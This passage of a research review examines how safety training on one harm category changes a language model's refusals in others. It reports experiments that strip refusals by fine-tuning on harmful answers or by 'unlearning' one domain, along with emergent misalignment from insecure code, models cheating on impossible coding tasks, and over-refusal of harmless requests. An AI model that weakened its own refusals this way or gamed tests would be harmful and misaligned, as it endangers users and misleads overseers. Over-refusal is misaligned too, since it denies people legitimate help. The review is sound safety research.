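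Zhang and colleagues' behavioural test gives better evidence of whether training on one category helps or hinders refusal in others. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, after which it complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. They then trained it for ten epochs on a single refusal from one category and tested it on a general set of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 0.6% after a refusal about illegal activity, 1.2% after one about privacy and 16.4% after one about malware. The other eight categories gave results in between. The updates from one category must therefore have helped with many others. Each category had only one example, so the difference between privacy and malware may only reflect the choice of example. The model was also recovering refusals it had already learned, which may be easier than learning them for the first time.

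Work on detecting unsafe prompts gives mixed evidence about whether gradients from different harm categories align or conflict. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang et al., 2024) paired prompts with the reply "Sure" and found that unsafe prompts produced similar gradients on certain rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. Using only two unsafe and two safe prompts as references, it separated unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest by this similarity, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.936 out of 1. But it chose those rows and columns because the unsafe reference prompts had similar gradients there, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the model. Refusal training may also push the model towards a particular refusal, which is different from pushing it away from "Sure".

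In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) raised the score to 0.955 by ignoring the signs of the gradient components. When they put the signs back, their score fell to 0.575. The drop may come from their formula, which divides a prompt's similarity to unsafe references by the sum of its similarities to safe and unsafe ones. With signs included, that sum can be negative or close to zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that unsafe prompts often have similar gradients with opposite signs, which would be a reason to expect conflict. Xie and colleagues kept the signs and still reached 0.936.

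### Why the wording of a refusal matters

The gradient of a linear layer has a simple form that helps to explain why refusals for different harms might agree. At one position in the text, it depends only on the layer's input x and the error signal δ that comes back from its output. For two examples, the dot product of the gradients is

g₁ · g₂ = (δ₁ · δ₂)(x₁ · x₂).

The gradient for a full reply sums many such terms, but one is enough to show that similar activations don't guarantee similar gradients. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) infers that malicious prompts and wrongly refused harmless prompts share gradient directions because their activations are similar. But if the model is trained to refuse the malicious prompts and answer the harmless ones, the errors can point in opposite directions, and then the similarity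 of the activations makes the gradients conflict.

The error at the output layer is the model's probability for each possible next word, with 1 subtracted for the target word. Suppose the first word of a model's reply can only be "Sorry", "You" or "Sure", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for both a fraud prompt and a self-harm prompt. If both target replies start with "Sorry", both errors are (−0.8, 0.2, 0.6). Their dot product is positive (1.04), so the gradients point in similar directions as long as the activations are similar.

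Now suppose the self-harm reply should start with "You", as in "You don't have to face this alone". Its error becomes (0.2, −0.8, 0.6), and the dot product with the fraud error drops to 0.04. Both examples make "Sure" less likely, but each makes a different word more likely in its place. Later in training, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The errors are then (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, −0.6, 0.2), with a dot product of −0.44. Gradients for replies specific to each category could therefore agree while the model is learning not to comply, and conflict once it is learning which safe reply to give. This conflict need not weaken protection, since both replies are safe.

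Actual refusal data often mixes shared and specific wording. Zhang and colleagues print one example for each of their 11 categories, and ten of the replies begin with "I cannot". The replies then differ. For example, the one about retirement savings suggests a licensed adviser, while the one about market manipulation mentions legal standards. A guard model that writes "unsafe" followed by the name of a category is trained on a similar mix. Training on the first word should align the gradients for fraud and self-harm, but training on the category names may not.

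Shared wording probably isn't the only reason gradients agree. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of those harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. Insecure code and harmful advice have little text in common, so something else must make their gradients similar. However, these gradients come from training a model to do harm, and a ranking does not establish that any of the similarities were positive.

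### Conflict between safety and ordinary tasks

There is much more data on gradient conflict between safety and ordinary tasks than between harm categories. For example, *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the gradients for a customer's task and for safety when the customer's data is clean, falling to −0.16 as harmful examples are added. Research on ordinary tasks helps show how much gradient conflict affects a model's behaviour, but not whether learning to refuse fraud requests conflicts with learning to refuse self-harm requests.

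*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing less conflicting examples protects a model during ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before this training, the models complied with at most 6.2% of harmful requests. The table gives the percentages after training on random examples and on the least conflicting examples according to two selection methods.

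| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflicting, first method | Least conflicting, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

In the second row, choosing the least conflicting examples reduced harmful compliance from 83.0% to 54.2%. Less conflict went with less damage in this case, but the model still complied with over half of the harmful requests. The second method was less reliable and made the result worse for one model. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

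The second half of that conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The first method ranked examples by how closely their gradients resembled those from training on harmful answers, so the lowest-ranked examples in Alpaca may still have conflicted with safety somewhat. Guo and colleagues do not report those examples' cosines. The ranking also used gradients computed at one point, and those gradients could change over five epochs of training.

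Still, they have a plausible explanation, based on the curvature discussed earlier, for how training can damage refusals without much gradient conflict. They estimated the sharpest curvature of the safety loss in each part of the model. In one part of the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold after the harmless training, compared with 1.2-fold for a science question-answering task. With curvature that sharp, even small updates can disrupt refusals. This kind of general drift could also explain a loss of protection against fraud after training on malware.

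### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with examples from perhaps ten harm categories. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) is one possible source. It labels 19 categories, but a question and answer can have several labels, and some categories are strongly correlated. Categories that contain the same examples will have similar gradients simply because of that overlap, so the test should use only examples with a single label. Each prompt would appear once with a refusal from a common pool, shuffled across categories, and once with a reply specific to its category. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of the harm from that of the wording. Each category would also need harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, because conflict between harm categories seems most likely on these prompts.

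*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a method that could also measure conflict between harm categories. It takes 400 examples of insecure code written for an educational purpose and 400 examples of ordinary insecure code, computes each example's gradient in one layer (a vector of more than 26 million numbers), and calculates the cosine between every pair of gradients. The study then subtracts each column's average from the resulting matrix. This makes groups easier to see, but it would be misleading in a test for conflict because even a positive cosine becomes negative if it is below its column's average. A study of harm categories should therefore report the original cosines.

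It should also report them separately for each layer, because agreement in one layer can cancel conflict in another. Chen and colleagues trained only layers 12 to 22 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so their method would need extending to the other layers. Measurements at the start, at several points during training and at the end would show whether agreement turns into conflict, as in the example with "Sorry" and "You".

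Noise makes gradients look less similar than they are, so a cosine near zero may just mean that there were too few examples. One control is to split each category at random into two halves and compare their average gradients. Call the cosine between two halves of the fraud examples c(F, F′), and the cosine between half the fraud examples and half the self-harm examples c(F, S). A corrected estimate is then

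c(F, S) / √(c(F, F′) · c(S, S′)).

If gradients from the two halves of each category have a cosine of 0.4, a cosine of 0.3 between fraud and self-harm gradients becomes 0.75 after correction (0.3 / 0.4). Repeating the calculation with shuffled category labels would show how much the values vary by chance.

The last part would test whether conflict predicts worse performance. The easiest version is to take one small training step on malware and check whether the fraud loss changes as the dot product predicts. Even this prediction may be rough. Chen and colleagues used gradients from harmful prompts to predict how one update would change a model's preference for refusing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37 across three models. Optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the update for each parameter, so the prediction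 should use the rescaled step instead of the raw gradient.

Full training runs would then compare training on each category alone with training on every pair. Ten categories would require 10 single runs and 45 paired runs. Chen and colleagues took 9.53 minutes on one GPU for ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, and at that rate all 55 runs would take under nine hours per random seed. To control for general drift, the single runs could use text unrelated to safety in place of the second category.

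The scoring would have to count different kinds of reply as safe. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, for instance, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of ten fixed phrases such as "I cannot". Under that rule, a supportive answer to someone in distress could count as a failure.

If the pairs with the most negative gradient cosines also lost the most protection, developers could use gradients to find combinations that reduce protection before training on them. The correlation might well be weak, since Mueller and colleagues found little or no link between gradient conflict and performance on new examples in other kinds of tasks.

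## Does training on one kind of harm change behaviour on another?

Training on one kind of harm often changes behaviour on others, usually in the same direction. Training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request tends to weaken its refusals of other kinds, and training it to refuse one kind tends to make it refuse more of everything. The main evidence for a trade-off, in which a model gets better on one harm and worse on another, concerns privacy and fairness, and it is weaker than it first appears.

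### Privacy against fairness

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, trained chat models on 1,000 examples of good answers about privacy and found that the models' answers about fairness got worse. They scored fairness as the share of answers that a judge model rated appropriate, using questions that invite prejudice, such as whether women are less intelligent than men. They scored privacy the same way, using privacy questions such as a request for an actor's home address.

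The paper's main results come from different runs, in which Qian and colleagues trained the models on the 1,000 privacy examples together with 1,000 fairness examples. When they trained all of Qwen2-7B's parameters on this mixture, its fairness score fell from 0.668 to 0.542 and its privacy score rose from 0.741 to 0.790. Training on the privacy examples alone lowered fairness much further, to 0.365, and raised privacy to 0.827. The table gives fairness scores for three models. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

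| Model and method | Fairness before | After privacy examples only | After privacy and fairness examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, all parameters | 0.668 | 0.365 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2-7B, LoRA | 0.668 | 0.558 | 0.445 |
| Mistral-7B, all parameters | 0.623 | 0.529 | 0.557 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 0.623 | 0.493 | 0.506 |
| Vicuna-7B, all parameters | 0.550 | 0.451 | 0.405 |
| Vicuna-7B, LoRA | 0.550 | 0.363 | 0.386 |

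Fairness fell and privacy rose in all six privacy-only runs, so training on one kind of harm can coincide with worse behaviour on another. The mixed runs are harder to explain as competition between the two goals, because fairness stayed below its starting point in all six even though half of the examples were about fairness. In two of the mixed runs, fairness ended lower than after training on privacy alone.

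One possible reason is that the fairness examples were worse than the answers the models already gave. Qian and colleagues used keywords to select them from BeaverTails, and three annotators then filtered them. With the mixed data, fairness scores also tended to be higher when the training set was smaller, as expected if the fairness examples lowered them.

The paper has no run on the fairness examples alone, which would help to separate these explanations. If Qwen2 had scored 0.50 after such a run, its score of 0.542 after mixed training would be positive transfer from privacy, whereas a fairness-only score of 0.75 would make that result strong evidence of interference.

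For privacy, the comparison is possible because the paper includes privacy-only runs. Across the six pairs of runs, adding the fairness examples changed the privacy score by between −0.037 and +0.090. The score fell in four pairs, but in three of those it fell by only about 0.003 or less. The mixed runs took twice as many training steps, so the pairs aren't exactly matched, but there is little sign that learning about fairness interfered with learning about privacy.

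Some of the results look more like general damage. When Qian and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the mixture, its fairness score fell from 0.739 to 0.548 and its privacy score from 0.750 to 0.676. The model had started with the highest scores on both measures. Qian and colleagues suggest that conflicts inside the optimisation may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that 2,000 new examples disrupted some of the model's earlier safety training.

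After training on privacy alone, the models also did worse on a third kind of harm, toxic content. The share of appropriate answers to questions about it fell from 0.672 to 0.450 in Qwen2, from 0.530 to 0.402 in Mistral and from 0.398 to 0.367 in Vicuna. A control run on the same amount of text unrelated to safety would show how much of the drop is due to the privacy content.

The measurement may also be flawed. In several answers printed in the paper, the unmodified Qwen2 continues the user's question before answering it. Asked whether it can identify someone's nephew by his voice, it first adds, as if it were the user, that it has a recording and wants to use it for security. Chat models rarely do this when prompted in their usual format, so the scores may partly reflect how reliably each model treated the prompt as a question to answer.

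### The coupled-neuron explanation

Qian and colleagues think the trade-off arises because networks use the same components for several purposes, so privacy training changes components that fairness also depends on. They call these components coupled neurons, although each "neuron" is a single weight, one number in one of the model's matrices.

To find the coupled weights, they gave every weight W an importance score for a set of examples:

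I(W) = average of |W · ∂L/∂W|.

A weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. For a single example, a weight of 0.5 where the loss has a slope of 0.2 gets a score of 0.1. Qian and colleagues computed the scores once with fairness examples and once with privacy examples, and selected the weights that ranked near the top both times. They excluded any that also ranked high on 128 ordinary examples, then set the remaining selected weights to zero without further training. In Mistral, this removed at most about 30 of the 59 million weights in each feed-forward block.

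Fairness and privacy scores both rose in all four models. Qwen2 went from 0.668 to 0.750 on fairness and from 0.741 to 0.845 on privacy, while its results on general benchmarks hardly changed. Zeroing random weights did not improve both scores, so the gains depended on which weights were zeroed.

The result is striking for so small a change, but it doesn't establish that coupled weights cause the trade-off, because Qian and colleagues zeroed the weights in the original models, before any privacy training. One could test the cause by freezing those weights during privacy training and checking whether fairness still fell.

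The result also doesn't quite fit the theory. If fairness and privacy pulled a weight in opposite directions, setting it to zero should, to a first approximation, help one and hurt the other, but both improved. The importance score can't show whether the two goals pull a weight in the same direction or in opposite directions, because it takes the absolute value, which discards the direction.

The models may just have become more cautious. After the change, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often on both sets of questions. Greater caution would raise both scores. The general benchmarks would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions about people or groups, because they mostly test knowledge, reasoning and classification.

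Qian and colleagues also report that zeroing the weights reduced the mutual information between the model's representations of fairness questions and of privacy questions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so estimating it requires paired observations. There is no natural way to pair fairness questions with privacy questions. If the pairs are random, the true mutual information is zero for any model, so it is unclear what the reported reduction measures.

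### When refusals weaken in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite kind of change in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They trained two open models to stop refusing in one domain, then measured refusals in seven. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that Mistral-7B refused. For the last column, the researchers repeated the safety run but also trained on some ordinary harmless text and on retained examples, in which the model refuses requests from the other domains.

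| Test domain | Before | Change aimed at cybersecurity | Change aimed at safety | Change aimed at safety, with retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
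| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

The change aimed at cybersecurity lowered safety refusals from 94% to 64% but barely affected bias refusals. The change aimed at safety had much broader effects, and lowered bias refusals from 96.5% to 39.5%. Qwen showed a similar asymmetry. The cybersecurity change lowered its safety refusals only from 98% to 91%, while the safety change lowered its cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13%.

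This asymmetry is probably partly due to the breadth of the "safety" category. Mushtaq and colleagues drew the safety prompts from several general collections of harmful requests, but took the cybersecurity prompts from a single benchmark. A change that covers many kinds of request has more opportunity to affect other categories. The safety change also seems to have reduced the models' general tendency to refuse, since Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

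General loss of ability is a less likely explanation. Both models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by about one point or less in these runs. (Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before the score on part of that test fell by three points, so this was partly by design.)

Toxicity refusals held up best after the safety change, at 96.5% in Mistral and 71% in Qwen, while cybersecurity refusals fell to 10% and 13%. This fits the earlier suggestion, from the category residuals that Park and colleagues measured, that hate might keep some protection when a model's general harm signal weakens and malware might keep less. The match is loose because the domains don't correspond exactly. Toxicity refusals also started at 100%, so the models may have been so far from complying that a moderate change didn't show.

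The retained examples helped in some domains more than others. Cybersecurity refusals recovered completely in Mistral, from 10% to 69.5%, but bias refusals rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%. With another training method Mushtaq and colleagues tried, bias refusals recovered from 45% to 96%. A model can therefore comply in one domain and still refuse in others, at least when its training includes examples of both behaviours. How far compliance spreads seems to depend on both what the training leaves unspecified and what the domains have in common.

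Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for signs of the spread in the models before changing them. They computed a vector for each of the two target domains from activations in an early layer, then compared it with activations for prompts from the other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with all the other domains, which matches the pattern of lost refusals. Two target domains are a small sample, however, and a mixed set of prompts may explain both the broad overlap and the broad loss of refusals.

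### Why a shared loss is not a conflict

It is tempting to read these results as evidence that safety goals interfere, but they are closer to evidence of the opposite. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the refusal losses for cybersecurity and safety. Training a model to stop refusing cybersecurity requests raises the first loss, which is roughly a step along +g₁. By the first-order rule from earlier, the second loss then changes by approximately

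ΔL₂ ≈ +η g₁·g₂.

If safety refusals weaken too, L₂ has risen, so g₁·g₂ is positive and the two gradients agree. Ordinary refusal training steps in the opposite direction, along −g₁, so by the same formula it should lower L₂ and strengthen safety refusals.

The symmetry holds only for small training steps. Over a whole training run, refusals may be easier to break than to build, and a model that already refuses nearly everything harmful has little room to improve. Still, these experiments establish coupling, meaning that a change in one domain carries over to another. Coupling can cause refusals for one kind of harm to weaken when someone weakens those for another, but it may also let protection spread.

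Most of these experiments also train on one objective after another, which can give different results from training on both together. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares training orders for two very different kinds of refusal. Models that learned to refuse harmful requests first, and questions beyond their knowledge second, lost much of their general ability. Models trained in the reverse order kept it and still learned both kinds of refusal.

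Joint training provides a little evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the method of safety training. The version trained with the newer method, safe completions, was at least as safe as the other in every harm category. They trained both versions on all the categories, so the experiment can't isolate how training on one affects another. But it suggests that a large change in safety training can improve safety in some categories without reducing it in others.

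Work on removing weights also points to a shared mechanism. *The Tug of War Within* looked for weights that two goals have in common, whereas *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights using one type of harmful request and tested the effect of removing them on other types. Removing these weights reduced harmful answers to the other types too. For each pair of types, the researchers identified the weights with prompts in the first category but not the second, and tested on prompts in the second but not the first. The experiment did not involve training, however.

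### Does protection spread too?

One way to find out is to train a model to refuse every harm category except one, then test it on the omitted category. Repeating this for each category would show which ones benefit from training on the others. No one seems to have published this experiment for refusal training, though several studies have trained on a single category and tested on others.

As described earlier, a single refusal from one category restored most of Llama-2's refusals after harmful training had removed them. *Safety for Whom?* reports a similar spread in a model whose refusals had not first been removed. Training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political persuasion made it safer in other domains as well. The model also refused more harmless requests, and according to the paper, the two effects can't be separated unless both are measured.

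*C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 700 refusals from one harm category at a time, with no harmless examples. The resulting model could refuse every harmful prompt and nearly every harmless one. This would look like perfect transfer to all the other categories on a test that scores only harmful prompts, but it would be more accurate to say that the model had learned to refuse without learning much about harm.

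*Safety for Whom?* reduced refusals of harmless prompts by training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the same topic. In a held-out test, the model refused between 3% and 8% of harmless political prompts when trained with the pairs, and 49% when trained without them. These figures come from the target domain, so they don't measure how much of the extra protection in other domains remains once a model has learned a more precise boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, which is probably more important to a developer.

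A larger experiment at OpenAI comes closest to leaving a category out, although it deals with good conduct in general rather than refusal. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes models rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. In the most relevant run, 5% of the training data consisted of health conversations that rewarded such behaviour, and the other 95% was ordinary data. The comparison model was trained with the same compute on ordinary data alone.

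The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. On a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, for example, the score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tried the reverse and left health and science out of the special data, the model still improved on tests of health and mental health.

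They also included a control that most studies of refusal lack, in which they kept the same conversations from many domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from the topics alone.

This is fairly good evidence that a behaviour learned in one domain can spread to others, and refusal might spread from malware to fraud in the same way. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because honesty requires much the same thing in medicine and in programming, while what makes a request harmful differs from one category to the next. A model might carry over the tendency to refuse and still misjudge which requests are harmful.

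The effect also varies between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiments with public data. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They attribute the weaker results mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

Protection that spreads from training on other categories may also be weaker than protection from direct training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted training and test prompts into 11 harm categories plus one for everything else. It compared ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version.

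| Share of the training data | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Categories below 5% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Categories at 5% or more | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Models gave harmful answers about 1.8 times as often in categories with little training data as in those with more, which suggests that protection doesn't spread perfectly from one category to another. Staged training reduced both rates without changing this ratio much. The comparison is only a correlation, and economic harm may be harder to recognise than physical harm. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training data and had a harmful-answer rate of 32.6% under ordinary training, while physical harm made up 12.2% and had a rate of 8.3%.

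### What decides whether a behaviour spreads

Recent work on reinforcement learning offers a way to describe this spread more exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training changes traits that the reward does not target. Let s be 1 if a reply shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how often the trait appears is then

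ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies with the trait tend to become more likely. The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. For traits inside the model, such as the strength of an activation, the full equation has a second term, because the same reply may score differently after the step. A refusal remains a refusal, so that term is zero here.

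Suppose a model refuses a fraud request with probability 0.6, and a training step on malware raises this to 0.75. Then ω is 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 for refusals and 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for other replies. The average of ω·s is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.6. The covariance is therefore 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, which equals the rise in the probability of refusal.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict whether training on malware will affect behaviour on fraud. That requires measuring ω on fraud prompts. But Soubki and colleagues' experiments illustrate when to expect a side effect. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints had correlated with reward,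 so training reinforced it, even though hints were not part of the reward criterion.

The same reasoning helps to explain the results on refusal. If every training prompt is harmful, the model can score well by always refusing, without learning what made the prompts harmful. That habit then spreads easily to other categories and to harmless prompts. If half the prompts are harmless near-twins that call for a helpful answer, always refusing is right only half the time, so the model has to rely on something more specific. Whether what it learns also applies to fraud depends on how the harmful and harmless prompts differ. Training on pairs that differ in the user's intention might help across categories, but training on pairs that differ in a technical detail of malware probably wouldn't.

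Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same question with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither study is about harm categories, but the method would be easy to apply to them. A developer could train a model to refuse malware requests, estimate the covariance on fraud prompts and on similar but harmless prompts after every few updates, and see whether protection against fraud or over-refusal was spreading faster.

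## Do models trained on many harms protect unevenly or refuse too much?

Finished models protect better against some harms than others, and most still refuse some harmless requests. Neither problem proves that harm categories interfered with each other in training, because a fair comparison requires models trained on a single category, which developers rarely publish. Results from finished models do show how uneven the protection is, and experiments on over-refusal suggest that developers can reduce errors on harmful and harmless prompts at the same time.

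### How uneven the protection is

In *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 language models. The tests cover nine areas, including safety alignment (whether a model avoids harmful answers), jailbreak robustness, privacy and over-refusal. Scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means a model refuses few harmless requests.

Most of the tests divide their prompts into categories. For each of these tests, Deniz and colleagues subtracted a model's worst category score from its best, then averaged these gaps within each area. A model that scored 98 in its best category and 82 in its worst would have a gap of 16 points.

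| Area | Average gap | Average standard deviation | What the categories are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 16.8 | 5.6 | Mostly kinds of harm |
| Jailbreak robustness | 47.0 | 17.8 | Methods of attack |
| Over-refusal | 41.1 | 12.4 | Kinds of harm and kinds of wording |

The large gap for jailbreaks, 47.0, is between methods of attack rather than categories of harm. A model may refuse a harmful request framed as role-play but comply with one written in code.

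The safety alignment gap is the relevant one here, and some of it is due to chance. CatQA, one of the tests in that area, has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 per category if they are evenly spread. With samples this small, a model with a true score of 95% in every category would still have an expected gap of about 11 points between its best and worst categories. Some gaps are too large to be explained by chance. On WildGuard, another test with about 150 prompts per category, xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two of the five categories and below 70 in the other three.

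Models seem less consistent on harmless requests than on harmful ones, since the over-refusal gap is 41.1. This would fit the earlier suggestion that conflict between harm categories shows up mainly as refusals of harmless prompts. However, XSTest, one of the over-refusal tests, has only about 25 prompts per category, and many of its categories concern wording, such as words with two meanings.

Even a real gap in scores between harm categories is poor evidence of interference. If fraud is harder to recognise than violence, two models, one trained only on fraud and the other only on violence, could show the same gap as a model trained on both. Interference could also lower every category's score by ten points and leave the gap unchanged. The 121 models also differ in training data, size and safety policy, so a low score for sexual content, for example, may reflect a developer's decision to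 allow more of it.

A model's protection can also become uneven without any new safety goal. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The safety alignment score fell from 96.6 to 73.4, while privacy fell only from 78.6 to 73.5. Robustness to small changes in the wording of ordinary language tasks fell further, from 56.9 to 2.6.

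### Privacy compared with other areas

Deniz and colleagues also checked whether models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. Privacy correlated only weakly with most areas, averaging 0.13 (ignoring signs), and they conclude that standard safety training doesn't address it. But they also found a correlation of 0.38 between privacy and safety alignment, so models that avoided harmful answers tended to protect personal information somewhat better. If refusal training regularly damaged privacy, this correlation would probably be negative. Still, a positive correlation across models can't rule out damage within one of them, because a careful developer may do well on both for unrelated reasons.

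Some individual models do look like examples of a trade-off. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o, its predecessor in the comparison, and its jailbreak robustness rose from 51.4 to 90.2, but its privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4. One possible explanation is that the changes OpenAI made to improve jailbreak resistance also weakened privacy protection.

I would be wrong to read that much into one pair of models, and the details make it less convincing.

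The model that Deniz and colleagues call GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, so the comparison is between models of different sizes. GPT-4o had the highest privacy score of any model, so its successor was likely to score lower. Two of the four privacy tests also check whether a model reproduces email addresses or personal details from documents that may have been in its training data. A model could do worse on those tests because it memorised more, regardless of its refusal training.

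Privacy scores fell by more than two points in five of the study's seven pairs of successive models. The two largest falls, for GPT and Llama, were in pairs whose models differ in size. In the two pairs with equal parameter counts, privacy fell by 6.8 points (Qwen, 14 billion parameters) and 4.1 points (Gemma, 27 billion). Grok's privacy score rose by one point, and Deniz and colleagues accept that better models don't have to be worse at privacy.

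They nevertheless conclude that developers should replace "monolithic safety tuning" with modular designs, and warn that gains in one area will otherwise keep causing losses in others. They didn't test a modular design, and separate modules might have the same gaps if those gaps come from scarce data or a harder category.

### When one category improves and another gets worse

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, allow closer comparisons because each applies the same tests to several models from one company. The table gives results from a report OpenAI published in August 2026. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy.

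| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
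| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 |

Newer models often do better than older ones on some harms and worse on others. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on non-violent illicit behaviour and hate, but worse in the other five categories. Some of these differences are tiny. Every extremism score in the table matches a multiple of 1/53, rounded to three decimals, which suggests that the test had 53 conversations. If so, the fall from 0.943 to 0.906 comes from two of them.

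The change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant is more informative, because OpenAI had also compared these two models in May, using an earlier version of the tests. In May, the newer model scored higher on both kinds of illicit behaviour but lower on hate, at 0.827 compared with 0.904 for the older model. On the August tests, both models scored 1.000 on hate. The drop in the hate score therefore depended on the test, which shows why OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

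The gore score fell both times, from 0.867 to 0.703 in May and from 0.812 to 0.604 in August, so this is a fairly reliable case of one category getting worse while others improved. But the June update raised the gore score to 0.827 and improved both illicit categories further. Whatever caused the decline, OpenAI reversed it without giving up its gains on illicit behaviour. In the terms introduced earlier, this would be weak negative transfer at most.

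Sometimes every reported category improves. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the previous one in categories as different as illicit behaviour (from 0.63 to 0.97), hate (0.87 to 1.00) and personal data (0.90 to 0.97). But the tests focus on areas where OpenAI thought existing models were weakest, which favours the new model. OpenAI built its text tests in a similar way, around cases that existing models were handling badly. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different prompts, could score better on such a test.

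Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic explains that the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely.

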